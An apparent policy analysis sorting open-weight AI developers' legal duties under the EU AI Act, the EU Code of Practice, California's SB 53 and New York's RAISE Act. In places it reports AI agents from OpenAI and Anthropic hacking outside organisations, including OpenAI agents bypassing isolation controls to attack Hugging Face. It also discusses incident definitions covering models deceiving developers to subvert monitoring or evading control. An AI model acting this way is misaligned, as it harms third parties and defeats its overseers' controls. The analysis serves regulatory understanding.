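The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and how developers monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than thirty companies how they comply with copyright law.

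An open-weight developer would have least to report about monitoring. A truthful answer would satisfy a request for information, but the Commission might still find the developer's monitoring inadequate under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies that received requests. Euractiv asked five developers, including Meta and Mistral, which both publish weights, whether the Commission had contacted them, but none replied immediately.

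The first known investigation concerns two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating them after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. She also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

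The Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the main training run, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have little power over a developer's conduct before release, when an open-weight developer still has full control of the weights. The developer would still need to finish its testing by the day of publication, because the duties would apply from then.

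The Commission has so far only threatened to recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying on 11 September, in answer to a question about OpenAI's agents, that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". None of these reports describes a request to withdraw or recall any model, or any action against an open-weight model, so how the Commission would treat released copies is untested.

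The legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but they did not change these rules. The European Commission's online edition marks amended passages, and it marks none in Article 53 or Article 93. The definitions of withdrawal and recall are also unchanged. The evidence for Article 55 is less direct, but the Commission's list of proposed changes included none to the duties in that article. The best-known change, a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, does not directly affect the Commission's powers over models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

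Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days after that cutoff, so the extension does not cover it. The Commission does not require developers to retrain the older models if they cannot redo past work or if important training information is missing, provided they disclose and justify this. This is a limited concession about training data, but it shows that the Commission accepts that some past actions cannot be undone.

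### The duties sorted

The exemption column applies to open-source models without systemic risk. "Not applicable" marks duties that only models with systemic risk carry.

| Provision | Duty | Open-source exemption | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 52 | Notify the Commission that a model will cross the threshold | Not applicable | Release-time |
| Article 53 | Keep technical documentation | Yes | Continuing information |
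| Article 53 | Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | Continuing information |
| Article 53 | Have a copyright policy | No | Release-time, and again for any further training |
| Article 53 | Publish a training-data summary | No | Release-time, plus any updates the template requires |
| Article 54 | Appoint an EU representative | Yes | Release-time |
| Article 55 | Evaluate the model | Not applicable | Release-time, then continuing information |
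| Article 55 | Assess systemic risks | Not applicable | Continuing information |
| Article 55 | Mitigate systemic risks | Not applicable | Unsettled; may limit release of very dangerous models |
| Article 55 | Track and report serious incidents | Not applicable | Continuing information |
| Article 55 | Protect the model and its infrastructure | Not applicable | Release-time for published weights; continues for servers and unreleased versions |
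| Article 93 | Restrict or withdraw a model on request | No | Not control-dependent if it covers the developer's own supply and efforts to stop others |
| Article 93 | Recall a model on request | No | Unsettled; control-dependent if a result is required |

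## Sorting the EU Code of Practice measure by measure

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but Article 55 gives little detail on how to do so. The Code of Practice supplies that detail in its Safety and Security chapter, which has ten commitments divided into 32 measures. A developer that publishes its weights and hosts nothing can probably perform 30 of the measures. The other two concern what a developer does when a model proves too dangerous after release, and one of them, Measure 4.2, may require it to recall the model.

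### What signing means and who has signed

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. However, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways. Those other ways remain open, so a developer that could not perform one measure would not necessarily break the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code signals how much rigour regulators may expect from non-signatories too.

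In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported 26 first signatories in August 2025, and the Commission listed 28 in April 2026. By September, eight of those 28, including Accexible and Lawise, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined.

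The signatories include Amazon and Mistral, which publish the weights of leading models, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have also published weights. They do not include Nvidia, the Chinese companies behind most of the strongest open-weight models, or Meta, which said in 2025 that it would not sign. Many signatories probably have no model that the safety chapter covers. The chapter's chairs say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, that they assumed while drafting that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

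### Assessing the risks

A signatory writes a framework describing how it assesses and limits systemic risks (Measure 1.1). It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model reaches the market, or by 15 February for the hypothetical release of 1 March 2027. This is a release-time duty. The signatory must also review the framework at least once a year, update it when necessary and give the AI Office each version within five business days (1.3 and 1.4). The reviews continue after publication, but a publisher can do them with the information it has.

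Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. For each risk, it develops scenarios, gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be (2.1 to 3.4). It then compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk (4.1).

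A signatory has to do all this before release. Measure 1.2 requires it to repeat the process when a regular update is due, or if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A developer that has published its weights can repeat it using its own copy and whatever it has learned about other people's copies. These are therefore continuing information duties, although most of the work comes before release.

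Under the chapter's appendices, a developer that plans to publish a model cannot assess only the version it will upload, with its safeguards intact. The appendices list "release and distribution strategies" and the ease of removing a model's safeguards among the possible sources of systemic risk. Testers must also be as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and fine-tuning is one of the suggested techniques.

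Appendix 2 lets a signatory skip outside evaluations and some reporting for a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one that is no riskier than a model already assessed or on the market before the Code came out. The comparison covers safeguards as well as abilities, so a developer's first open release would be hard to qualify. If the earlier model runs behind filters on the developer's servers, publishing the weights of an equally capable model allows misuse that the filters would have stopped. The comparison would be easier if the earlier model were also open-weight.

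Measure 1.2 also requires signatories to keep mitigating risks throughout the model's lifecycle, based on what they learn. A publisher can release a corrected version, warn users or give other people tools to defend themselves. Whether these steps are enough depends on the danger, as under Article 55, so Measure 1.2 is unsettled.

### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate post-market monitoring" to find out whether a model's risks may have become unacceptable and whether its documents need updating. The signatory must gather information about the model's abilities, behaviour and effects, and consider eleven listed methods, but need not use them all.

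Nine of the eleven methods work even if the developer does not host the model. A developer that publishes its weights can collect user feedback and reports of licence violations, open a channel for anonymous reports, pay people who find faults, support outside research, and search malware collections and public forums for signs of misuse. The main method it loses is logging the model's inputs and outputs, although it could still look for watermarks in material that people post. The other is monitoring features that outsiders cannot see, and the example given is the hidden reasoning of models whose weights cannot be downloaded.

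A signatory must monitor the model inside a finished AI system only if the signatory itself provides or deploys that system. This part of the measure therefore covers only hosted copies. The hypothetical developer would have to monitor its own hosted version but not applications that others build with the downloaded weights.

Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the Appendix 2 shortcut. The chapter lists publishing the weights as one way to give access, so an open release can immediately satisfy the requirement for the most capable version. If the developer also has an unpublished version that answers every request, it would have to let evaluators use that version too, for example on its own premises.

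Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, interpret the Code as encouraging open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and user warnings, because monitoring after release is so difficult. Developers will probably put most of their effort there, but nothing in the safety chapter excuses them from monitoring.

Under the glossary, post-market monitoring lasts until the "retirement of the model from being made available on the market". An open-weight developer could delete its files and argue that it had retired the model, but other sites might still be supplying copies, and the definition does not specify whether supply by others counts. This ambiguity affects how long the developer must keep monitoring, but not its ability to do so.

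### Whether to proceed, restrict or recall

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, supplying or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Before release, an open-weight developer can comply as easily as a closed one by keeping the weights private until it has made that judgment.

Each signatory sets its own criteria, so two developers could reach different decisions about the same model. CSET sees some protection in this approach because signatories must set their criteria in advance and cannot adjust them to suit a launch. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers are not held accountable for their choices about what counts as safe and when to stop testing.

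The criteria must include a safety margin in case people disable the safeguards or the model's abilities improve after the assessment. Both become more likely once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues go further and recommend setting the danger threshold at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

If the risks become unacceptable after publication, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to take "appropriate measures" to ensure that they are acceptable and will remain so. In particular, it must restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". A publisher can restrict its own supply by changing the licence for future downloads, a kind of restriction the chapter gives as an example. It can withdraw the model by deleting its files, but it cannot enforce a recall.

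Article 93 raises the same difficulty when the Commission requests a recall, and there the more lenient reading seemed better supported. Measure 4.2 is less favourable to developers who publish weights. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose, so a request to delete a dangerous model is not appropriate if the people who would misuse the model will ignore the request. The glossary also defines "use" as use by the signatory "or other actors", which suggests that the risk must also be acceptable when strangers run downloaded copies.

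A publisher could point out that the Act's definitions take precedence over the Code's, and that the Act's definition of recall covers measures that aim at a recall even if they don't achieve it. A developer that hosts nothing might also argue that it is not "proceeding" with anything. Other measures treat publishing weights as normal, so the drafters probably did not mean to forbid it.

These answers do not remove the separate duty to ensure that the risks remain acceptable. A strict reading would not forbid open release in general, because it matters only if a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. In that situation, Measure 4.2 belongs in the control-dependent group, because a closed developer could comply by switching the model off, whereas a developer that had published the weights could have complied only by not releasing them.

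Under the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, Z.AI suspends release when a model crosses a red line, but if a published model is reclassified as unacceptable, "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses" (Tse et al.). Z.AI is not a signatory to the Code, so it has not also committed to Measure 4.2.

### Safeguards in the model

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the developer will release the model. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a required minimum, so robustness is compulsory. The eight mitigations then listed are only examples, and a signatory can choose others.

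One example is monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs, which a publisher can do only on copies it hosts. Another is staged access, such as not making the weights downloadable "initially", a word that implies the developer may publish them later. A publisher can use most of the others, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data and training the model to refuse some requests.

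A developer that publishes a model's weights has to meet Measure 5.1 at release, because it must build safeguards into the weights before uploading them. This is harder if users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and if no available safeguard is robust enough, the developer has to keep the weights private.

### Security until publication

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect models from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Under Measure 6.1, they decide which attackers to defend against, and these must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. Measure 6.2 requires defences sufficient to protect against those attackers. The appendices list these defences in detail, including a register of every device that stores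 the weights, encryption and background checks on staff.

These duties last only until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. This end point is explicit in the chapter, while the Act's recital has only the phrase "if appropriate". Both measures are therefore release-time duties for published weights. The appendices' requirements on storage, access and staff checks likewise refer to "unreleased" weights. If the hypothetical developer hosted a version with extra training and did not publish that version's weights, it would have to keep protecting them.

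A model is also exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one downloadable model, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. This exemption also applies to closed developers' models, and any open-weight release can count as the downloadable model, whether or not its developer signed the Code. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, which may have meant that Amazon did not have to protect Ergo's weights during the month before it released them.

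That example also shows how hard the exemption is to apply. Kimi scored higher than Ergo on Raschka's general index, but Ergo did better on the longest of Amazon's private software tasks. The chapter has no test for which model is inferior when each is better at something. A cautious developer would claim the exemption only if its model were weaker in every ability relevant to a systemic risk, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be unusually good at designing pathogens.

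### Reports, updates and internal governance

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the signatory describes the model, justifies the decision to proceed, sets out the risk assessment and safeguards, includes any outside evaluations and explains whether the model materially changes the risks from AI more widely (7.1 to 7.5). The signatory must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For an open release, one such condition might be the discovery of a way to restore, with few resources, a dangerous ability the developer had removed.

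The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model reaches the market (7.7), but a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full report. The delay matters more for open weights, because thousands of people might already have downloaded the model by the time the full report showed something alarming, whereas a closed developer could still restrict access.

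Measure 7.6 requires an update when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Examples include a serious incident, a material change in how people use the model, and new evidence that earlier tests were misleading. A publisher can learn of all of these without controlling released copies. The signatory has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update and then five business days to give it to the AI Office.

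The signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip this update in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report
- the signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month
- the model is similarly safe or safer, under Appendix 2, for every identified risk.

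Before relying on the first exception, a publisher would have to check whether the model's "affordances" have changed, even though published weights do not change. Affordances include the tools and computing power available to a model, and other people may have connected the published model to much better tools. If the hypothetical developer submitted its report on 1 March 2027, the next would be due by 1 September, but the death it discovers on 1 June would probably require an earlier one.

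Commitment 8 concerns the developer's own organisation, so signatories can meet it without access to released copies of a model. They must assign responsibility for managing risk, provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage a healthy attitude to risk (8.1 to 8.3). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the allocation of responsibility as the part that most needs clarification and provides a detailed checklist for it.

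Commitment 10 requires signatories to keep technical records for at least ten years after release. The records must explain how AI systems use the model, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". Signatories must also publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this limited duty to publish because it reduces outside scrutiny.

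### Reporting serious incidents

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for serious incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories, social media and research. They must also tell users, downstream modifiers and companies that build on the model how to report incidents to the developer or the authorities. The AI Office has since opened its own reporting channel for these companies, as Mätzler notes. An open-weight developer can put the instructions on its download page, even though it does not know who will read them.

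The signatory must report what it knows about the dates, harm, victims, chain of events and model involved, and how it has responded or intends to respond (9.2). It must also state what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that authorities have an explicit duty to act after a serious incident under the rules for high-risk systems, while for models the Commission has discretion over whether to intervene.

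The report must also include an analysis of the cause, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. A hosted developer can often find these in its logs. A publisher may have only a news story and perhaps a modified copy that someone else posted. But signatories report "to the best of their knowledge" and record what they do not yet know, so a publisher can comply with an incomplete report. The Commission's November 2025 reporting form has fields for the same information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

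Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for the first report. Each deadline runs from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The dates below assume the signatory becomes aware on 1 June 2027.

| Type of incident | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3 June |
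| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days | 6 June |
| Death | 10 days | 11 June |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 16 June |

The hypothetical developer would have to report the death by 11 June. If someone had used the modified copy to attack a hospital's network and a patient had died, the cyberattack would bring the deadline forward to 6 June. If the developer knew about the death on 1 June but had no reason to link it to its model until 5 June, the ten-day reporting period would end on 15 June.

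The modified copy probably counts as the developer's model here. The glossary's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, and Measure 9.1 expressly provides for reports from people who modify one. It does not state that the original developer is responsible for every modification, so the status of a heavily modified copy is open to argument.

After the first report, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident is resolved when the signatory has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to "assess and mitigate" the related systemic risks. If the hypothetical developer published a corrected version and a warning on 1 July, and these were enough to resolve the incident, its final report would be due by 30 August.

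But the AI Office might decide that a corrected version does not mitigate the risk while the dangerous copy remains in use. The incident would then stay unresolved, and the developer could have to report every four weeks indefinitely. It could still comply by reporting what it knew, so Measure 9.3 remains a continuing duty to provide information. Measure 9.4 requires the developer to keep the records for at least five years.

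### The measures sorted

If a measure contains several duties, the table groups it by the most demanding one. "Mostly before release" marks work that a signatory completes before release and repeats only when it must reassess the model or update its Model Report.

| Measure | What the signatory must do | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Create a safety framework | Release-time |
| 1.2 | Keep assessing and mitigating risks | Unsettled |
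| 1.3 | Review and update the framework | Continuing information |
| 1.4 | Give the framework and updates to the AI Office | Continuing information |
| 2.1 | Identify systemic risks | Continuing information, mostly before release |
| 2.2 | Develop risk scenarios | Continuing information, mostly before release |
| 3.1 | Gather background information | Continuing information, mostly before release |
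| 3.2 | Evaluate the model | Continuing information, mostly before release |
| 3.3 | Model how harm could occur | Continuing information, mostly before release |
| 3.4 | Estimate probability and severity | Continuing information, mostly before release |
| 3.5 | Monitor the model after release | Continuing information; monitoring inside the signatory's own systems covers hosted copies only |
| 4.1 | Set and apply criteria for acceptable risk | Continuing information, mostly before release |
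| 4.2 | Proceed only if risks are acceptable; otherwise restrict, withdraw or recall | Control-dependent if a published model becomes unacceptable |
| 5.1 | Build appropriate safeguards | Release-time |
| 6.1 | Decide which attackers to defend against | Release-time for published weights |
| 6.2 | Protect the model from them | Release-time for published weights |
| 7.1 | Describe the model | Continuing information, mostly before release |
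| 7.2 | Justify proceeding | Continuing information, mostly before release |
| 7.3 | Document risks and safeguards | Continuing information, mostly before release |
| 7.4 | Include external reports | Continuing information, mostly before release |
| 7.5 | Report changes to the wider risk landscape | Continuing information, mostly before release |
| 7.6 | Update the Model Report | Continuing information |
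| 7.7 | Give the report and updates to the AI Office | Continuing information |
| 8.1 | Assign responsibility for risk | Continuing information |
| 8.2 | Provide resources | Continuing information |
| 8.3 | Promote a healthy risk culture | Continuing information |
| 9.1 | Look for serious incidents | Continuing information |
| 9.2 | Record and report what is known | Continuing information |
| 9.3 | Meet the reporting deadlines | Continuing information |
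| 9.4 | Keep incident records | Continuing information |
| 10.1 | Keep technical documentation | Continuing information |
| 10.2 | Publish summaries where necessary | Continuing information |

Four measures are release-time measures, 26 are continuing information measures, one is control-dependent and one is unsettled. Twelve of the 26 involve work mostly before release. Classifying those 12 by when most of the work happens would give 16 release-time measures and 14 continuing information measures, but would not change how many require control.

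The three measures on internal governance fit their group poorly because they require a developer to organise itself as well as handle information. I placed them in it because they still apply after release, and a developer that has published its weights can carry them out. A reader who gives more weight to the Act's definition of recall could also move Measure 4.2 to the unsettled group.

Measure 5.1 can be disputed from the other direction, because Commitment 5 applies "along the entire model lifecycle". A regulator could argue that safeguards must therefore still work a year after publication, when people may have found new ways to remove them. Measure 5.1 would then be unsettled for the same reason as Measure 1.2.

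How Measure 3.5 is classified depends on what "appropriate" monitoring means for a very dangerous model. If the AI Office decided that only logs could reveal someone privately planning an attack, monitoring such a model would require the developer to keep control of its weights. The measure's wording makes this unlikely, since logging is one optional method among eleven.

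## Sorting the duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act directly requires a developer to monitor, patch, restrict or recall a model after release. A developer that publishes its weights and hosts nothing can perform every duty the two laws spell out. But both laws also require large frontier developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so a company that has promised to monitor or roll back its models can face a penalty for failing to do so. In the incident reporting rules, the definition of a "critical safety incident" fits hosted models better than released copies, and a death involving a downloaded copy may not be reportable.

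### Who the laws cover

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to the law firm DWT (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite repealed the original text and replaced it with one that follows California's closely, often word for word.

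Both laws cover any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have extra duties. Only they face the main penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

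Open-weight models have no exemption. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines "deploy" as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights fits that definition at least as well as running a hosted service does. California's Department of Technology must consider every year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating, taking into account the open-source community's views.

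*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) applies the RAISE Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. A closed developer could avoid the law by working elsewhere and blocking customers in the state, but an open-weight developer cannot stop people in New York from running copies. Releasing weights can therefore bring a developer under the law, even though none of the law's duties requires keeping control of the weights.

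A federal challenge could still overturn both laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as possible prime targets of President Trump's executive order directing federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws.

### Reports, unreleased weights and internal use

Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can put all this in an ordinary model card.

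A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and must publish another only when it deploys a substantially modified version itself. If the hypothetical developer published a heavily retrained, corrected version on 1 July 2027, it would need a new report by that day, but it would not need one for versions that other people make and share.

Under both laws, the framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer, and the developer must then do what it has described. This duty ends for any weights the developer publishes, because they are no longer "unreleased". Neither law contains a separate duty to protect weights.

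Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months by default. A developer can set a different schedule itself in California but needs the regulator's agreement in New York. Developers can write these summaries whether or not they have published the weights, because the summaries cover models they run themselves.

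Every frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had published its model's weights would struggle to use this exception if it publicly claimed that it could withdraw the model from everyone.

Some duties exist in only one state, and none of these requires access to released copies. California protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large frontier developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the investigation. New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement about their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates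 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that developers must register by 1 January 2027. The hypothetical developer would therefore register two months before releasing its model.

### How a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, reviews them before deployment, and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Neither law prescribes particular mitigations, so a developer planning an open release could promise to filter its training data, test fine-tuned versions before release, and publish warnings and corrections afterwards. It could keep all these promises without controlling released copies.

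The penalty section in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation, and New York's law has an equivalent provision. A developer's legal duties therefore depend partly on what it chooses to put in its framework.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's framework says, "We monitor all deployed frontier models for misuse and will roll back any model that causes a critical safety incident." The developer can keep both promises while it only hosts its models. On 1 March 2027 it publishes the weights, which counts as deployment under both laws. From that day it can't keep either promise for released copies, so it has created two control-dependent duties for itself.

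A court might accept that the developer meant only its own service. The developer could avoid the argument by adding "on our own service" to the sentence, which would limit both promises to hosted copies.

The hypothetical developer could also drop the promises from its framework. Both laws allow changes if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It should make the change before it releases the weights, because a change in June would not excuse its failure to comply since March.

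Neither law forbids a developer from weakening its framework, so the threat of a penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. New York limits this somewhat by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists this requirement among the protections that go beyond California's. An open-weight developer would probably have to explain what it would do about a dangerous copy of its model that it cannot reach.

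Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The accusation does not show how a court would interpret a framework, and only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

Safety promises can also create liability under more general laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July cyberattack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint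 alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Because that law covers business practices generally, a developer too small for SB 53's penalties could face a similar claim if it promised to withdraw dangerous models and then published their weights.

### Testing the incident definition on a released copy

A developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of its frontier models. Both laws define such an incident as any of four events:

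- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

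Once a developer has published the weights, anyone may download them, so taking a copy from the developer's page is neither unauthorised access nor theft. Whether a modification is unauthorised depends on the licence. The MIT licence lets people modify the weights for any purpose, so removing the safeguards is authorised even if the modified copy later contributes to a death. Amazon's licence for Ergo allows modification only if the user follows an acceptable-use policy, so fine-tuning the model for a forbidden purpose would arguably be unauthorised. A developer with a strict licence might therefore have to report a death that a developer with a permissive licence would not have to report.

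Neither law states whose authorisation matters. An intruder who altered the copy on a hospital's computers would lack the hospital's permission, even if the developer's licence allowed modification. The legislators were probably thinking mainly of theft and tampering at the developer, since the framework provision on "unauthorized modification or transfer" covers only unreleased weights. But the incident definition omits the word "unreleased", so the hospital case could qualify as an incident.

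Catastrophic harm is easier to apply to released copies because it does not depend on a licence. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its deployment of it, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

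- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If a released copy of a model gave expert help with a nerve agent that killed 60 people, the developer would almost certainly have to report the incident. The defense that it could not foresee what a modified copy would do looks weak, because people so often remove safeguards from published weights. The laws exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so the developer could not avoid reporting by showing that a rival's open-weight model gives the same advice.

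On its most natural reading, this part of the definition would not cover a single death. It might not cover a billion-dollar cyberattack either, if human hackers directed the model throughout.

Neither law defines "loss of control", but it probably does not mean the developer's loss of control over the weights. That reading would make every death or injury caused by a released copy reportable, yet both laws treat making a model available for copying and modification as a normal form of deployment. The definition of catastrophic risk also refers to a model evading its "developer or user", which suggests that the legislators had in mind a model acting against whoever is running it. On that reading, the developer would have to report a death if a downloaded agent caused it by ignoring its user's instructions and cutting a hospital's power, but not under this heading if the user had told the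 agent to do it.

The part about deception hardly applies to released copies, because the developer has no monitoring in place for them to subvert. A downloaded copy that deceived the company running it would not qualify.

The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the difference. Xinhua reports an allegation that about 700 agents attacked the site over roughly two and a half days, and says OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions any deaths or injuries, so loss of control alone would not make the attack reportable. It could still be reportable if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If a stranger had run the same agents from downloaded weights, the developer would probably have had nothing to report.

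The narrowness is partly deliberate. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. The law's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that also includes property damage from tampering with weights, but only to identify which employees it protects.

Whether the hypothetical developer must report the death it discovers on 1 June 2027 depends on facts it may not have. It would have to report if the modified copy had escaped its user's control, and arguably if the modification had breached the licence and led to the death. If the licence allowed the modification and the user deliberately killed one person, neither state would require a report. The EU Code of Practice probably would, since it covers any death in which the model was involved.

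### Modified copies and the clause New York left out

A modified copy probably still counts as the original developer's model. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", so someone who fine-tunes a frontier model would have to use more than 10^26 operations themselves to become a frontier developer, even though both laws include later fine-tuning when they measure a model's training.

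DWT likewise concludes that companies that only host, license or build on another developer's model are not frontier developers. This leaves a gap in what the states will learn, because the original developer must report an incident but doesn't have the logs. A cloud company running the modified copy may have them, but it has no duty to report the incident.

Hochul addressed part of this problem in her memorandum on signing the original Act. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the relevant passage, under which a developer reporting an incident involving a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of its own knowledge. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, interpreted this as a way for developers to limit their liability by separating what was within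 their control from what others had done.

The final law does not contain that language. California's law has no such clause either, although both states let a developer file an amended report when it learns more. New York's law preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. That argument could help the developer in a dispute about blame, but it does not excuse a missing report.

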